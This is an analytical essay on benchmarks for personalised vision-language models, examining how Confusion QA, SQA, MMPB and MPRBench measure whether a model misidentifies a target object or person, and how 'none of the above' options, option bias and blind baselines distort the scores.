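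In a second task, the object was always present and the model had to draw a box around it. Xue and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72.46% of the time without any reference images. The question named the object's category, such as a bottle, and there was probably often only one good candidate. Supplying all the reference images lowered its score to 50.00% but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 64.49% to 82.61%, so the drop may reflect how Gemini 3.1 Pro handles boxes when it receives several images.

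In both tasks, the model did not know which bottle was meant. Guessing the most likely candidate usually worked when the target was certain to be in the picture, but was useless when the picture might contain somebody else's bottle. Ordinary questions in OP-Eval resemble the first situation, so the model could still reach 80.00%. Confusing questions are designed to make the same guess fail. A low score without reference images is mostly evidence that o1 followed its instructions.

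### What 57.66% can support

The reference images give the model what it needs to identify sks, but it still answered 42.34% of the confusing questions wrongly, compared with 4.89% of the ordinary ones. This is the result that bears on whether a VLM misidentifies objects when it has the means to identify them, and it is the experiment's best evidence for Bai and colleagues' claim.

The reference images raised accuracy by about 37 points on confusing questions and about 15 points on ordinary ones. The model therefore used them at least some of the time, and did not always describe the most prominent object. It may have compared the pictures but accepted a weak match, or used the reference images for only some targets.

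Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the two kinds of question. A score of exactly 57.66% requires at least 111 questions, with 64 correct, and the margin of error for 111 questions would be about ±9 points. It would be wider if questions about the same target tend to go right or wrong together, which seems likely. It is much less certain how well the result applies to other targets, because ten targets are fewer than 1% of those in OP-Eval. A few targets that are small, plain or usually photographed next to something more striking could lower the score considerably.

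The cause of the errors is also uncertain. Some are probably misidentifications, but the sample could contain many questions of the "kitchen item" kind, which a model can get wrong after finding the target. Others could be spatial errors or faults in the answer key. The example that Bai and colleagues gave for writing ordinary questions asks whether sks is the object on the left or the one on the right, which a model can answer only by identifying sks. If a good share of the ordinary questions were like this, a model that scored 95.11% on them must have been quite good at telling the target from other objects, and its failures on the confusing questions would be due more to the false premises. If the ordinary questions mostly asked about the colour or shape of the only object in view, misidentification remains the likelier explanation. The reported results are not enough to tell which is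 closer to the truth.

Breaking down the model's errors by target prominence and question difficulty would help with most of these doubts. Bai and colleagues already had ratings of how prominent the target was in each picture, and they sorted all questions into three levels of difficulty. If the errors were concentrated in pictures where another object stood out more than the target, that would be good evidence for a prominence shortcut. Bai and colleagues do not report this comparison for the confusing questions.

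### How the main results dilute the test

The main results don't list Confusion QA separately either. They give one accuracy for all questions about a single target and another for questions about several. InternVL, the open VLM on which Online-PVLM builds, scored 89.36% on the single-target questions, but only 57.86% on identification, which tests whether it can tell if sks is present. That is not far above chance. Bai and colleagues suggest that InternVL answered the questions by relying on prominent visual cues.

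This could hardly happen if confusing questions made up most of the set, and a rough calculation gives an idea of their share. Assume that the unnamed model in the ten-target experiment was the plain InternVL baseline, and that its accuracy with the reference images would be the same on the full set. If x is the share of confusing questions, then

89.36 = (1 − x) · 95.11 + x · 57.66

which makes x about 0.15. So confusing questions would be about 15% of the set. This is an estimate and depends on both assumptions. If the unnamed model was instead the version of InternVL with an augmented prompt, which scored 91.23%, the share would be about 10%.

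Because confusing questions make up such a small share of the total, a model can score high overall and still do poorly on them. Online-PVLM scored 94.14% overall. If the share is 15%, as estimated, it could have answered all the confusing questions and 93% of the ordinary ones correctly, or all the ordinary questions and only 62% of the confusing ones. A score of 62% would be barely better than the unnamed model's. If the share is 10%, the lowest possible score on the confusing questions is about 43%.

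The same problem affects comparisons between systems. PVIT, an earlier personalised model, scored 92.65% on the same questions, about 1.5 points less than Online-PVLM. Online-PVLM could have gained this lead by scoring ten points higher on the confusing questions and the same on the rest, or by scoring less than two points higher on the ordinary questions and the same on the confusing ones. It may well be better than PVIT or InternVL at answering confusing questions, but the published scores do not show it.

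### What Online-PVLM learned to distinguish

There is some reason to expect Online-PVLM to do well, because Bai and colleagues trained it to separate similar targets. The network that computes the vectors for sks, which they call the Omni Concept Embedder, produces 256 of them. They trained the system on 683 targets and tested it on 608 others. They also adapted the language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. During training, an extra objective compares targets and images in hyperbolic space, where the distance between two points u and v inside a ball of radius 1 is

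d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The denominator shrinks near the edge of the ball, so the same gap produces a larger distance there. Two points at 0 and 0.1 from the centre are about 0.2 apart by this measure. Two points at 0.85 and 0.95 in the same direction are about 1.15 apart, almost six times as far. This is meant to make small differences between similar targets large enough for the system to use.

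The full system reached 95.13% on identification for single targets. In a separate comparison, Bai and colleagues added three components in turn: a step that normalises the image features, the objective that separates targets, and the hyperbolic distance. Identification rose from 89.67% to 94.91%, halving the errors, but accuracy on questions rose only from 93.78% to 94.35%, removing about a tenth of the errors. Most of the remaining wrong answers must have had causes other than misidentification, unless better identification on Bing negatives did little to improve it in crowded pictures. In either case, the combined question score is a poor measure of how well a model recognises sks.

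Bai and colleagues also report failures. When captioning a picture with six distinct objects, the system wrongly described sks as one of the items hanging there. It also gave a wrong answer about whether sks was present in a picture where the target did not stand out. They attribute such errors to clutter and to differences in lighting or viewpoint between the reference images and the query image. The captioning error looks like a misidentification in a crowded scene, the situation they designed Confusion QA for, but they give no example of Online-PVLM answering a confusing question.

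### Little use by later researchers

Bai and colleagues promised to release their code and dataset, but other researchers seem to have made little use of the test so far. Yu and Kweon list the work among recent benchmarks for personalised models, but they tested ReCoG on three older sets of targets and a new one of their own. Xue and colleagues also cite it, but built their own benchmark. No separate Confusion QA score appears to have been published for any model released in 2026, or even for Online-PVLM.

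Results from related tests suggest that models from late 2025 and early 2026 still had the underlying problem. On the task with bottles and other everyday objects, Xue and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.47% with all the reference images and 82.35% with its own written descriptions in their place. The images seem to have given this model little information beyond what a description could provide, as one would expect if it matched objects by features that are easy to put into words. Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited more from the images, scoring 82.14% with them and 78.28% with descriptions. Even with the images, both models made errors on nearly a fifth of the test, which used yes-or-no questions about the object's presence and had no misleading options.

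Kim, Lhim and Park (2026) ran the most similar later test in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They wrote some of the wrong answer options to be true of a competing object, and found that misidentification was the most common error.

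## What a score means when "none of the above" is always right

Because "none of the above" is always the correct answer in Confusion QA, a model's score depends partly on how readily it picks that option. A low score could mean that the model often mistakes another object for the target, or that it finds the target but rarely rejects all the other options.

### Four imaginary models take the test

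Suppose a test has 100 questions like this one. A photograph shows the user's red mug, called sks, standing on a book, and a colleague's mug standing on a tray. The question asks what sks is standing on, and the options are "a tray", "a newspaper", "a plate" and "none of the above". In every question, "none of the above" is correct, and one of the other options fits the competing object.

Four hypothetical models take this test. The rejecter picks "none of the above" every time, without using the pictures, and scores 100%. The guesser picks at random and scores about 25%. The avoider finds sks and the book every time but never picks "none of the above", so it scores 0%. The misidentifier mistakes the colleague's mug for sks, answers "a tray" every time, and also scores 0%.

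So a model that ignores the pictures gets the best score, and the model that always finds the target ties with the one that never does. The 57.66% that Bai and colleagues measured is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have found every target but rejected the options only 57.66% of the time, or it may have picked the wrong object in the other 42.34% of cases. Any mixture of the two would give the same score.

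Constant answers can do well on other tests too. In 2026, researchers asked three models about 3D objects built from coloured blocks but withheld the pictures. The models answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors and were right 43% of the time. On another task they answered "0" every time and scored 51%. The researchers also turned a block-counting task into multiple choice, always listing the correct number third. One model, again without the pictures, picked the third option every time and scored 100%. A simple safeguard is to report the best score that any constant answer would get, which is 100% for Confusion QA.

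### Reluctance to reject every option

Real models behave somewhat like the avoider. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In suitable questions, replacing a wrong option with "none of the above" changed scores little, but replacing the correct option with it lowered scores by roughly 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 90.1% to 60.3%.

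Some of this drop may come from ambiguous questions. If the correct answer is "a fetus" and that option is removed, "an embryo" is close enough to be a plausible answer. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but its judgements agreed with human ones on only 72.4% of a sample of 200.

The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and then check whether it is listed. In subjects such as business ethics, a model has to compare the options, and one of them will usually look best. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models may often answer this way. A VLM could do the same with a picture, choosing the tray because it fits better than the other options. To recognize that every option is wrong, it would first have to work out that the mug is on a book.

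*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in VLMs. Its test, HumbleBench, has 22,831 questions about photographs. Each has five options, the last being "none of the above", which is correct for 14.57% of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy of the 27 models tested. It chose correctly 81.6% of the time when the answer was a specific option, but only 51.8% of the time when the answer was "none of the above". The figures for GPT-5 were 78.4% and 38.4%. The 27 models do not include the largest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

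People also find such questions hard. Five people answered a sample of HumbleBench questions, and when no specific option was correct, they picked "none of the above" 62.0% of the time. Without a human score for Confusion QA, it is unclear how far 57.66% falls below a person's score. The HumbleBench figure is only a rough guide, because its questions are different and the five people agreed with each other only moderately.

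The reluctance to abstain also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made questions unanswerable by removing the correct option, using the options from another question, or swapping the picture. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, on all three versions. It abstained on 78.1% of the questions with the wrong picture and 65.3% of those with another question's options, but on only 32.3% of those with just the correct option removed. A good confusing question is most like the version with the correct option removed, because its options have to be plausible enough to mislead.

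### When caution passes for recognition

A prompt can make a real model behave almost like one that always picks "none of the above." Hasanov and colleagues also tested models on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about pictures, with "unanswerable" among the options. LLaVA 1.6 answered 37.5% of the answerable questions correctly and rejected 33.2% of the unanswerable ones. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it rejected 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly. A test with only unanswerable questions would show the model's score nearly tripling but not its loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

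Tong and colleagues removed the correct specific option from every HumbleBench question, so that "none of the above" was always right, as it is in Confusion QA. The 20 open models they tested on this version picked it 26.6% of the time on average, about the rate expected from guessing. Cambrian did best, with 60.7%, but it had the second-lowest accuracy of all 27 models on the original questions. It also picked "none of the above" for 28.6% of the questions that had a correct specific option, compared with 4.7% for Gemini 3 Flash.

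### Matched questions and balanced accuracy

To expose a model that always answers "none of the above", a test also needs questions whose correct answer is a real trait of the target. The closest match to a confusing question keeps the same picture and wording but changes one option. In the mug example, "a book" would replace "a plate", while "a tray" would stay. The question about the doll's brand has no such match if the doll has no brand, so question writers would have to choose traits the target has. The trait should also be visible only in the query image. A model can learn from the reference images that the mug has a white star, but not that it is standing on a book.

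Let h be the share of confusing questions on which a model correctly picks "none of the above", and f the share of matched questions on which it wrongly picks it. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ [h + (1 − f)]

The table applies this to the imaginary models, each of which now answers 100 confusing questions and 100 matched ones. All values are percentages.

| Model | Correct rejections (h) | False rejections (f) | Balanced accuracy | True trait chosen | Both questions in a pair right |
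|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecter | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesser | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 6 |
| Avoider | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Misidentifier | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The rejecter loses its lead because its false rejections cancel out its correct ones. But all four models have a balanced accuracy of 50%, since none of them rejects the options more often when rejection is right. Balanced accuracy measures only that difference, so it cannot distinguish the avoider from the misidentifier. The rate at which they choose the true trait on the matched questions does distinguish them, because the avoider always chooses it and the misidentifier never does.

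Miyai and colleagues paired their questions in a similar way and gave credit only when a model got both right. GPT-4V answered 80.0% of the ordinary questions correctly, but it got only 50.5% of the pairs right when both questions offered "none of the above" and one lacked the correct option. A high score on pairs would rule out all four imaginary models, because even the best of them, the guesser, would get only 6%, though a low score gives little information about its cause. Averaging accuracy over the two sets of questions would be even less useful, because the rejecter and the avoider would both get 50%.

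Balanced accuracy can also rise when a model merely becomes more cautious. Tong and colleagues instructed 20 open models to choose "none of the above" if the visual evidence was insufficient. Correct rejections rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, false rejections rose from 5.2% to 11.2%, and average balanced accuracy rose from 60.3% to 63.1%. To check whether the models had become better at telling when to reject, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory,

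d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Under the assumptions of that theory, d′ stays the same if a model only becomes more willing to reject. The average fell slightly, from 1.15 to 1.02, so the instruction had made the models more cautious without making them more discerning. Someone who knows both h and f can detect such a shift, but a single combined score hides it.

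### Options that fit the picture

A model may be able to answer a matched question without using the question. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, gave five open VLMs the pictures or videos and the answer options from six benchmarks, but not the questions. The models still averaged 51.57%, compared with 61.11% with the questions. The researchers call this Easy-Options Bias, and it arises because the correct option tends to fit the picture better than the wrong ones. Even CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, reached 42.1% by picking the best-fitting option.

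They also report that, on five of the benchmarks, between 79% and 94% of the questions could be answered in this way by at least one of the five models. With four options, five models guessing independently would between them get 76% of the questions right (1 − 0.75⁵), so these figures are weaker evidence than the share of questions that all five models answered correctly. That share was between 14% and 35% on each benchmark, while independent guessing would give about 0.1%.

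To reduce the bias, the researchers had a language model write 128 wrong answers for each question, then kept four that fitted the picture well but differed from each other. On NExT-QA, a video benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy when it wasn't given the question fell from 62.3% to 25.6%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. When it was given the question, its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 50.4%. If some of the new "wrong" answers were acceptable, that would account for part of the second drop.

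In Confusion QA, the specific option that best fits the picture is wrong. In the doll example, a model that ignored the question and chose the best visual match would answer "SONY", and so would a model that mistook the earphone box for sks. Removing the question would help distinguish these two cases. If the model chose "SONY" as often without the question as with it, the answer would be weak evidence of misidentification.

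Matched questions partly solve this problem, because the book and the tray are both in the picture. But if the picture has no newspaper, a model could rule out that option and guess between the other two, getting half the questions right without understanding them. All the specific options should therefore name things in the picture.

### Withholding one input at a time

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models under four conditions: with the full input, without the question, without the image, and with only the options. A personalised test includes both reference images and a query image, and either can be withheld. Bai and colleagues withheld the reference images. Withholding the query image instead would show how many questions a model can answer just from knowing what sks looks like.

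Blind scores differ greatly between benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports a text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 visual tasks, without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. Most of these passes were probably lucky guesses, which a single run could not have shown.

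*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for guessing with a formula for the share of a model's performance that survives without the image:

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy expected by chance. Without images, one small model kept 83% of its score on the BLINK benchmark and 85% on MathVerse. After the correction for chance, these figures fell to 27% and 66%, so the images contributed much more to its score on BLINK than on MathVerse.

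These methods can mislead when "none of the above" is always right, because picking it is a sensible response to a missing picture. Tong and colleagues replaced the photographs in HumbleBench with random noise, and Qwen2.5-VL picked "none of the above" for 90.5% of the questions. When they kept the real photographs but removed the correct option, it picked "none of the above" for only 28.9%. On a test like Confusion QA, this model might well score higher with noise than with the pictures.

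*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Applied to Confusion QA, this rule could remove every question if just one model chose "none of the above" whenever it had no image. Blind scores are more informative on the matched questions, where a model has to name a specific trait to be right.

The wording of a question can also reveal that no option fits. The models in *TRAPSBench* (2026) detected questions with impossible wording, such as one about the weight of a colour, more readily than questions whose pictures lacked the necessary evidence, typically by a factor of about four. A model might therefore reject a confusing question because its premise sounds odd, without looking for the target.

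### The order of the options, and questions without any

The order of the options can matter most when their content does not determine which one to choose. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) studied decision models, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing an answer. Moving the only correct choice from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of one such model, Liquid d1, by at most four points. But when the list consisted of five identical copies of a correct choice, it favoured the first copy at least 97% of the time. A confusing question could have a similar effect on a model that avoids "none of the above", because only a resemblance to something in the picture would then favour one specific option over another.

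"None of the above" comes last in the published Confusion QA example, so a model that tends to pick the last option would benefit from that order. Shuffling the options on HumbleBench made little difference to most models, but Ovis-2 had tended to pick the last option. With shuffling, its correct rejections fell from 33.0% to 19.3% and its false rejections from 12.8% to 2.3%. Miyai and colleagues guarded against this kind of bias by rotating the options and giving credit only if the model was right every time.

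Even with shuffled options, the test still offers the model a way to reject the question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) notes that an explicit "unanswerable" option measures the model's judgement when prompted, which may differ from what it does when simply asked a question. The extra option can also lower accuracy. In the test by Miyai and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-34B was right on 53.2% of the pairs with a missing answer when it had to object in its own words, but on only 29.9% when "none of the above" was listed. The second version also told the model to reply with just a letter, which may have contributed to the drop.

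An open-ended version would ask what sks is standing on. The avoider would answer "a book" and the misidentifier "a tray", while the rejecter would have no "none of the above" to choose. But someone would have to grade the answers. If a model says "the desk", it may have picked out the wrong mug, or it may be loosely describing a mug on a book on a desk.

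## Wrong answers designed to show what misled the model

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can help trace a model's errors if each one fits a different mistake. Suppose the reference images show the user's red mug, labelled sks, full of pens. In a new photograph, the mug holds a spoon, and a colleague's mug beside it holds a toothbrush. The question asks whether sks contains a spoon, pens, a toothbrush or a flower. Choosing pens suggests that the model relied on the reference images, and choosing the toothbrush suggests that it confused the two mugs. The flower fits neither mistake.

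Three tests of personalised models rely partly on wrong answers designed to show what misled the model. The tests differ in which mistakes those answers correspond to, so they also differ in what they can show about misidentification.

### Answers that contradict the reference images

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Small-Large Collaboration*, noticed that several personalised models seemed to overfit to the reference images, relying on them and neglecting the new picture. To test this, they wrote the Special Question-Answer set (SQA) for Yo'LLaVA's test photos. Each of the 40 targets has at least two questions whose correct answers contradict something in its reference images or written description. In the published example, a young woman's description mentions a white sleeveless shirt, but her shirt in the test photo is black. The question is what she is wearing, with both colours offered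 as answers.

Yang and colleagues compared several systems on SQA and on ordinary questions about the same targets. These included Yo'LLaVA, which learns a few vectors for each target, and *MC-LLaVA* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which trains the vectors for several targets together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Ordinary questions | SQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yo'LLaVA | 92.9 | 71.3 |
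| MC-LLaVA | 93.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA with a text description | 91.3 | 72.5 |
| RAP | 91.7 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o with reference images | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o with a text description | 93.0 | 90.0 |

Yo'LLaVA and MC-LLaVA both lost more than 20 points, and LLaVA, the VLM on which both are built, lost almost as many without any training on the targets. LLaVA had only a written description of each target, and since the description mentions the white shirt, it could repeat that detail without using the photo. Yo'LLaVA and MC-LLaVA may make the same error through overfitting, if training stored the shirt in their vectors, but a model can evidently make it without such training. The more general fault is to rely on stored information over the picture. GPT-4o, which was also given text descriptions, did this much less.

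The scores also suggest that SQA is small. They all fit a set of 80 questions, the fewest possible with two per target, if some are averages over the three runs that Yang and colleagues made. If this inference is right, Yo'LLaVA answered 57 questions correctly and MC-LLaVA 58, a difference well within the margin of error of about ±10 points on each score. The drop of roughly 20 points from ordinary questions is too large to be due to chance, though SQA questions could also be harder in other ways.

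SQA is a weak test for misidentification. If the woman is the only person in the photo, a model can answer "black" by describing the clothes of whoever is there, without recognising her. If a model mistook someone else for her, that person's clothes might match neither option. MC-LLaVA's results support this reading. An and colleagues wanted to stop models from confusing one target with another, so they paired each target's name with photos of the others as negatives. With three targets and ten photos of each, this gives at least 60 negative examples. On the visual questions in MC-LLaVA's dataset, where many pictures show several targets, Yang and colleagues measured 89.0% for MC-LLaVA and 65.5% for Yo'LLaVA, but the two scored almost the same on SQA.

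### Marking some traits as changeable

Yang and colleagues' own system, SLC, gives more evidence about the cause of the SQA errors. A small VLM lists the targets it detects in the picture and their positions. A large VLM then divides each target's description into a permanent identity, such as "a golden retriever puppy", and changeable attributes, such as clothing. It answers two yes-or-no questions about whether something of that identity is in the listed position, and rejects the target if both answers are "no". The prompt for its final answer to the user includes a reminder that the changeable attributes may not be visible.

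LLaVA's SQA score rose from 72.5% to 82.5% when it ran the large model's steps without the small model, a gain of eight questions if there are 80. Without the small model it had no reported positions to check, so the gain probably came from treating clothing and similar traits as changeable. If so, LLaVA could already detect the black shirt but relied on the description instead. The small model's reports alone raised the score to 83.8%, and the full system reached 88.3%. With GPT-4o as the large model, SLC scored 90.0%, no better than GPT-4o with a plain text description.

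The yes-or-no checks are less useful against lookalikes. In one published example, the large model checks for "a cream-colored Siberian Husky with striking blue eyes", and another husky of that description in the same place would pass. The checks raised SLC's negative accuracy from 81.4% to 89.3%, but LLaVA with only a text description reached 90.3%, so the checks seem mainly to have removed false reports that the small model introduced.

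### Options that fit only the person or only the picture

*MMPB* is a much larger benchmark, with 10,017 image-question pairs and 111 targets: 50 people, 20 animals, 25 objects and 16 fictional characters. It tests 23 VLMs, most of which had no training on the targets. Each model received either a one-sentence description of the target or two reference images. About four fifths of the questions are yes-or-no. The rest are four-option questions about the target's appearance, activities or tastes.

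The wrong options in the four-option questions should block two shortcuts. At least one fits the target but not the picture, so a model cannot answer from the target's description alone. The others fit the picture but not the target, so it cannot answer just by describing the scene. In one question about what sks, the target person, is likely to be doing, "yoga" matches the person's tastes but not the scene, while "watching football" matches the scene but not the person.

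A blackout test suggests that the first of these safeguards worked. A model given a description but no picture should be able to narrow the options down to the true answer and the one that merely fits the target, then guess between them and score 50%. Six models scored 41.5% on the recognition questions, well above the 25% expected from pure guessing but still below 50%.

The options are less informative about misidentification. A model that answers "yoga" has relied on the description, as in SQA. One that answers "watching football" may have recognised sks but ignored the person's tastes. Only an option that is true of somebody else in the picture would indicate mistaken identity, and the guidelines for question writers don't require one. The guidelines also relax the rules for pictures with only one person or object. Of the 2,049 four-option questions, 1,250 are about preferences and 799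 are about recognition. *MMPB* reports how often models answered these questions correctly, but not which wrong options they chose.

A comparison between simple and crowded pictures comes closer to showing misidentification. Models detected the target about as well when other people or objects were present as when it was alone, but their answers to four-option questions were much less accurate in the crowded pictures. Misidentification would produce this pattern because the model would correctly report that sks is somewhere in the picture, then describe the wrong person. However, crowded pictures give question writers more material for plausible wrong options, and the rules for those options are stricter, so the questions could be harder even for a model that always finds the target.

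### Beagles, refusals and a tendency to say no

The animal questions in *MMPB* include a more direct test of recognition. Some of the pictures without the target show a different animal of what the paper calls the same species, which in practice can mean the same breed. If the target is a beagle, one picture without it might show a different beagle, and another might show a Shiba.

Models with only a text description did much worse on the same-species negatives than on the other negatives, while models with reference images did about as well on both. This is probably because one sentence about a beagle will fit many beagles, whereas a photo may show a marking that distinguishes this one. Yet descriptions worked better on the benchmark as a whole, averaging 63.8% against 57.8% for reference images. In a separate comparison of six models on recognition, even five reference images (73.3%) did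 not match one sentence (77.1%). Many of the questions evidently don't require telling lookalikes apart, so the method that is worse at this can still have the higher overall average.

Another possible reason why models with reference images rejected the second beagle is that they were more inclined to reject everything. *MMPB* measures this tendency by subtracting accuracy on pictures with the target from accuracy on pictures without it, so a positive difference means that the model leans towards rejection. The difference was positive in 72 of 92 cases, one for each combination of model, form of introduction (text or images), and whether a ten-turn conversation on other subjects came before the question. The conversation made the difference larger. A preference for the word "no" is not enough to explain this, because some questions ask whether sks is *not* in the picture. But if the measure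 pools all the yes-or-no questions, it also includes many that ask whether a scene matches someone's tastes.

This is the opposite of what Seifi and colleagues found for MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, which often reported targets that were absent. The difference may be due to training, since those two systems had learned to recognise each target from examples, whereas the models here had only a prompt. LLaVA without such training answered "no" every time in Nguyen and colleagues' test.

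Some errors in *MMPB* come from refusals rather than failed recognition. Several commercial models declined to identify people, even under the name sks, and one model gave evasive answers to 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15.8% overall with reference images, below the roughly 45% expected from random guessing. That score reflects a safety policy more than poor visual recognition. The commercial models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

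### A second person reaching for the potatoes

Kim and colleagues designed their benchmark, MPRBench, to include competing objects and people in the pictures. It has 1,667 questions about 69 people and 50 objects. For each target, the model receives reference images and a written profile with details such as habits, favourite foods and past events. They looked for crowded scenes that also contained something similar to the target. They inspected about 4,000 film stills and kept 120, and used an image generator where suitable photographs were scarce.

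The wrong options are designed to match three types of failure. In the first, misidentification, the model reasons about another person or object as if it were the target. In the second, it lacks or ignores the relevant personal information and falls back on common sense. In the third, it uses personal information that does not apply to the question.

One example asks what a man called Ivor will take next from a table of food. His profile lists roast chicken and treacle tart as favourites and Brussels sprouts as a dislike. The options are these three foods and mashed potatoes. The instructions for generating such questions say that the target stands still near a favourite and a disliked item, while a second person reaches for something the profile does not mention. A model that mistakes the second person for Ivor should predict the mashed potatoes. The treacle tart would be a favourite that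 is not on the table, so a model that chose it would be relying on the profile without checking the picture.

This is similar to the toothbrush in the mug example, but the mashed potatoes are also the only food that anyone is reaching for. According to the instructions, this movement should mislead the model. A model could identify Ivor correctly and still choose the potatoes because of it. The option therefore combines two mistakes, choosing the wrong person and being distracted by the most conspicuous action.

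Kim and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that misidentification was the most common, ahead of both kinds of failure with personal information. But if each question has one wrong option of each type, guessing alone would make misidentification a third of the errors, so only the excess over a third is informative. The weakest systems probably guessed a lot, since Yo'LLaVA scored 33.5% overall and chance is 25%. The category may also include errors that don't involve confusing faces. In one question that needs only the written profiles, a wrong option attributes the right behaviour to Piers instead of Saul, so a model that chose it would have confused their names.

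### Left and right from the target's point of view

The spatial questions show why a low score is hard to interpret without the breakdown. GPT-5 answered 66.1% of the 115 questions correctly. Yo'LLaVA answered 28.7% correctly, or 33 questions, and guessing would get about 29 right on average.

These questions require a model to find the target and then take its point of view. One question asks whether the player wearing number 4 is to the left, to the right, in front or behind from the perspective of another player, Elias. A model that picks the wrong player may well give the wrong direction. But a model that finds Elias can choose the same wrong option by confusing left and right, because the left side of someone facing the camera is on the viewer's right.

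Yo'LLaVA struggles with more than recognition. LLaVA, with the reference images and profile in its prompt, scored 46.1% on the spatial questions. It also beat Yo'LLaVA by 35.5% to 25.6% on questions that a model can answer from the profiles alone, without recognising anyone. Kim and colleagues suggest that extensive tuning may have weakened the reasoning of another system, RAP. That explanation doesn't quite fit Yo'LLaVA, which leaves the underlying model's parameters unchanged, though its learned vectors might still interfere with the use of a long profile.

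More reasoning did not help with the spatial questions either. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.6% on them, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 48.7%. On questions about when in an object's history a picture was taken, the reasoning version scored 88.6%, up from 43.0% for the standard version. Kim and colleagues conclude that models need to become better at locating the target. Trouble locating the target would explain the result, but so would a persistent difficulty judging left and right from another person's point of view.

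### Removing the competing object

Removing the lookalikes is a better way to test whether they cause errors. For one group of questions about what the target will do next, Kim and colleagues used an image editor to erase the lookalikes and leave the rest of the scene intact. All 12 systems improved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| System | Lookalikes present | Lookalikes removed |
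|---|---|---|
| Yo'LLaVA | 52.4 | 66.3 |
| R2P | 63.1 | 85.3 |
| LLaVA | 68.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 93.7 |

The two columns may cover slightly different questions. Kim and colleagues discarded edited pictures with visible flaws, and the percentages suggest 103 questions before editing and 95 after. If so, Yo'LLaVA got 54 right before and 63 after. Even if it had failed all eight of the missing questions, removing the lookalikes must have helped it with at least nine others. By the same reasoning, R2P gained at least 16 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least six. GPT-5's gain is less certain, because the loss of eight difficult questions could account for all of it.

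For most of these systems, the lookalikes did cause errors, but they may have done so by distracting the model rather than by being mistaken for the target. Erasing the second person from Ivor's table also removes the hand reaching for the potatoes, which would help a model that had only been distracted by it. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such distraction when they added irrelevant images to questions from five benchmarks. Three open VLMs lost accuracy even when they correctly identified which image the question was about. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers traced part of the effect to middle-layer connections through which the irrelevant images influenced the processing of the text. These were separate images rather than objects in one scene, but a second mug could have a similar effect.

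Kim and colleagues' best evidence for misidentification comes from a smaller experiment that kept the lookalikes in the image. They chose questions whose answer would change if the model picked the wrong person, and drew a box around the right one. LLaVA did much better with the box. Since the other people and the wrong options were still there, the most likely explanation is that LLaVA had often been reasoning about the wrong person. The box may also have helped it focus on a person it had already identified. Because the researchers chose only questions that depend on identity, the size of the gain does not show how common the error is in general.

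The profiles can mislead a model too. In another experiment, one wrong option described a man called Miles raising his arm to point. Kim and colleagues added a past event to his profile at which he had done the same. The picture and the correct answer stayed the same, yet most personalised models became noticeably less accurate when the profiles contained misleading details like this. This is another form of the SQA error, and it occurs without any confusion about who Miles is.

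### Telling a misidentification from a guess

The four options in the mug example would let a researcher estimate how many errors are guesses. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and chooses the correct answer 60 times, the competing object's trait 24 times, the reference images' trait 8 times, and the option that fits neither mistake 8 times. If guesses fall evenly on the wrong options, about 8 of the 24 answers that fit the competing object are also guesses, and the other 16 are probably misidentifications. The 8 answers that fit the reference images are no more than guessing would produce, so they are not evidence that the model is repeating what it has stored.

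None of the three tests allows this calculation. The published SQA question has only one wrong option, so a model that guesses wrong picks the same answer as one misled by a remembered shirt. *MMPB* would need to report how often models chose each option. In MPRBench, each wrong option is meant to match some failure, so there is no unrelated option that could be used to measure guessing.

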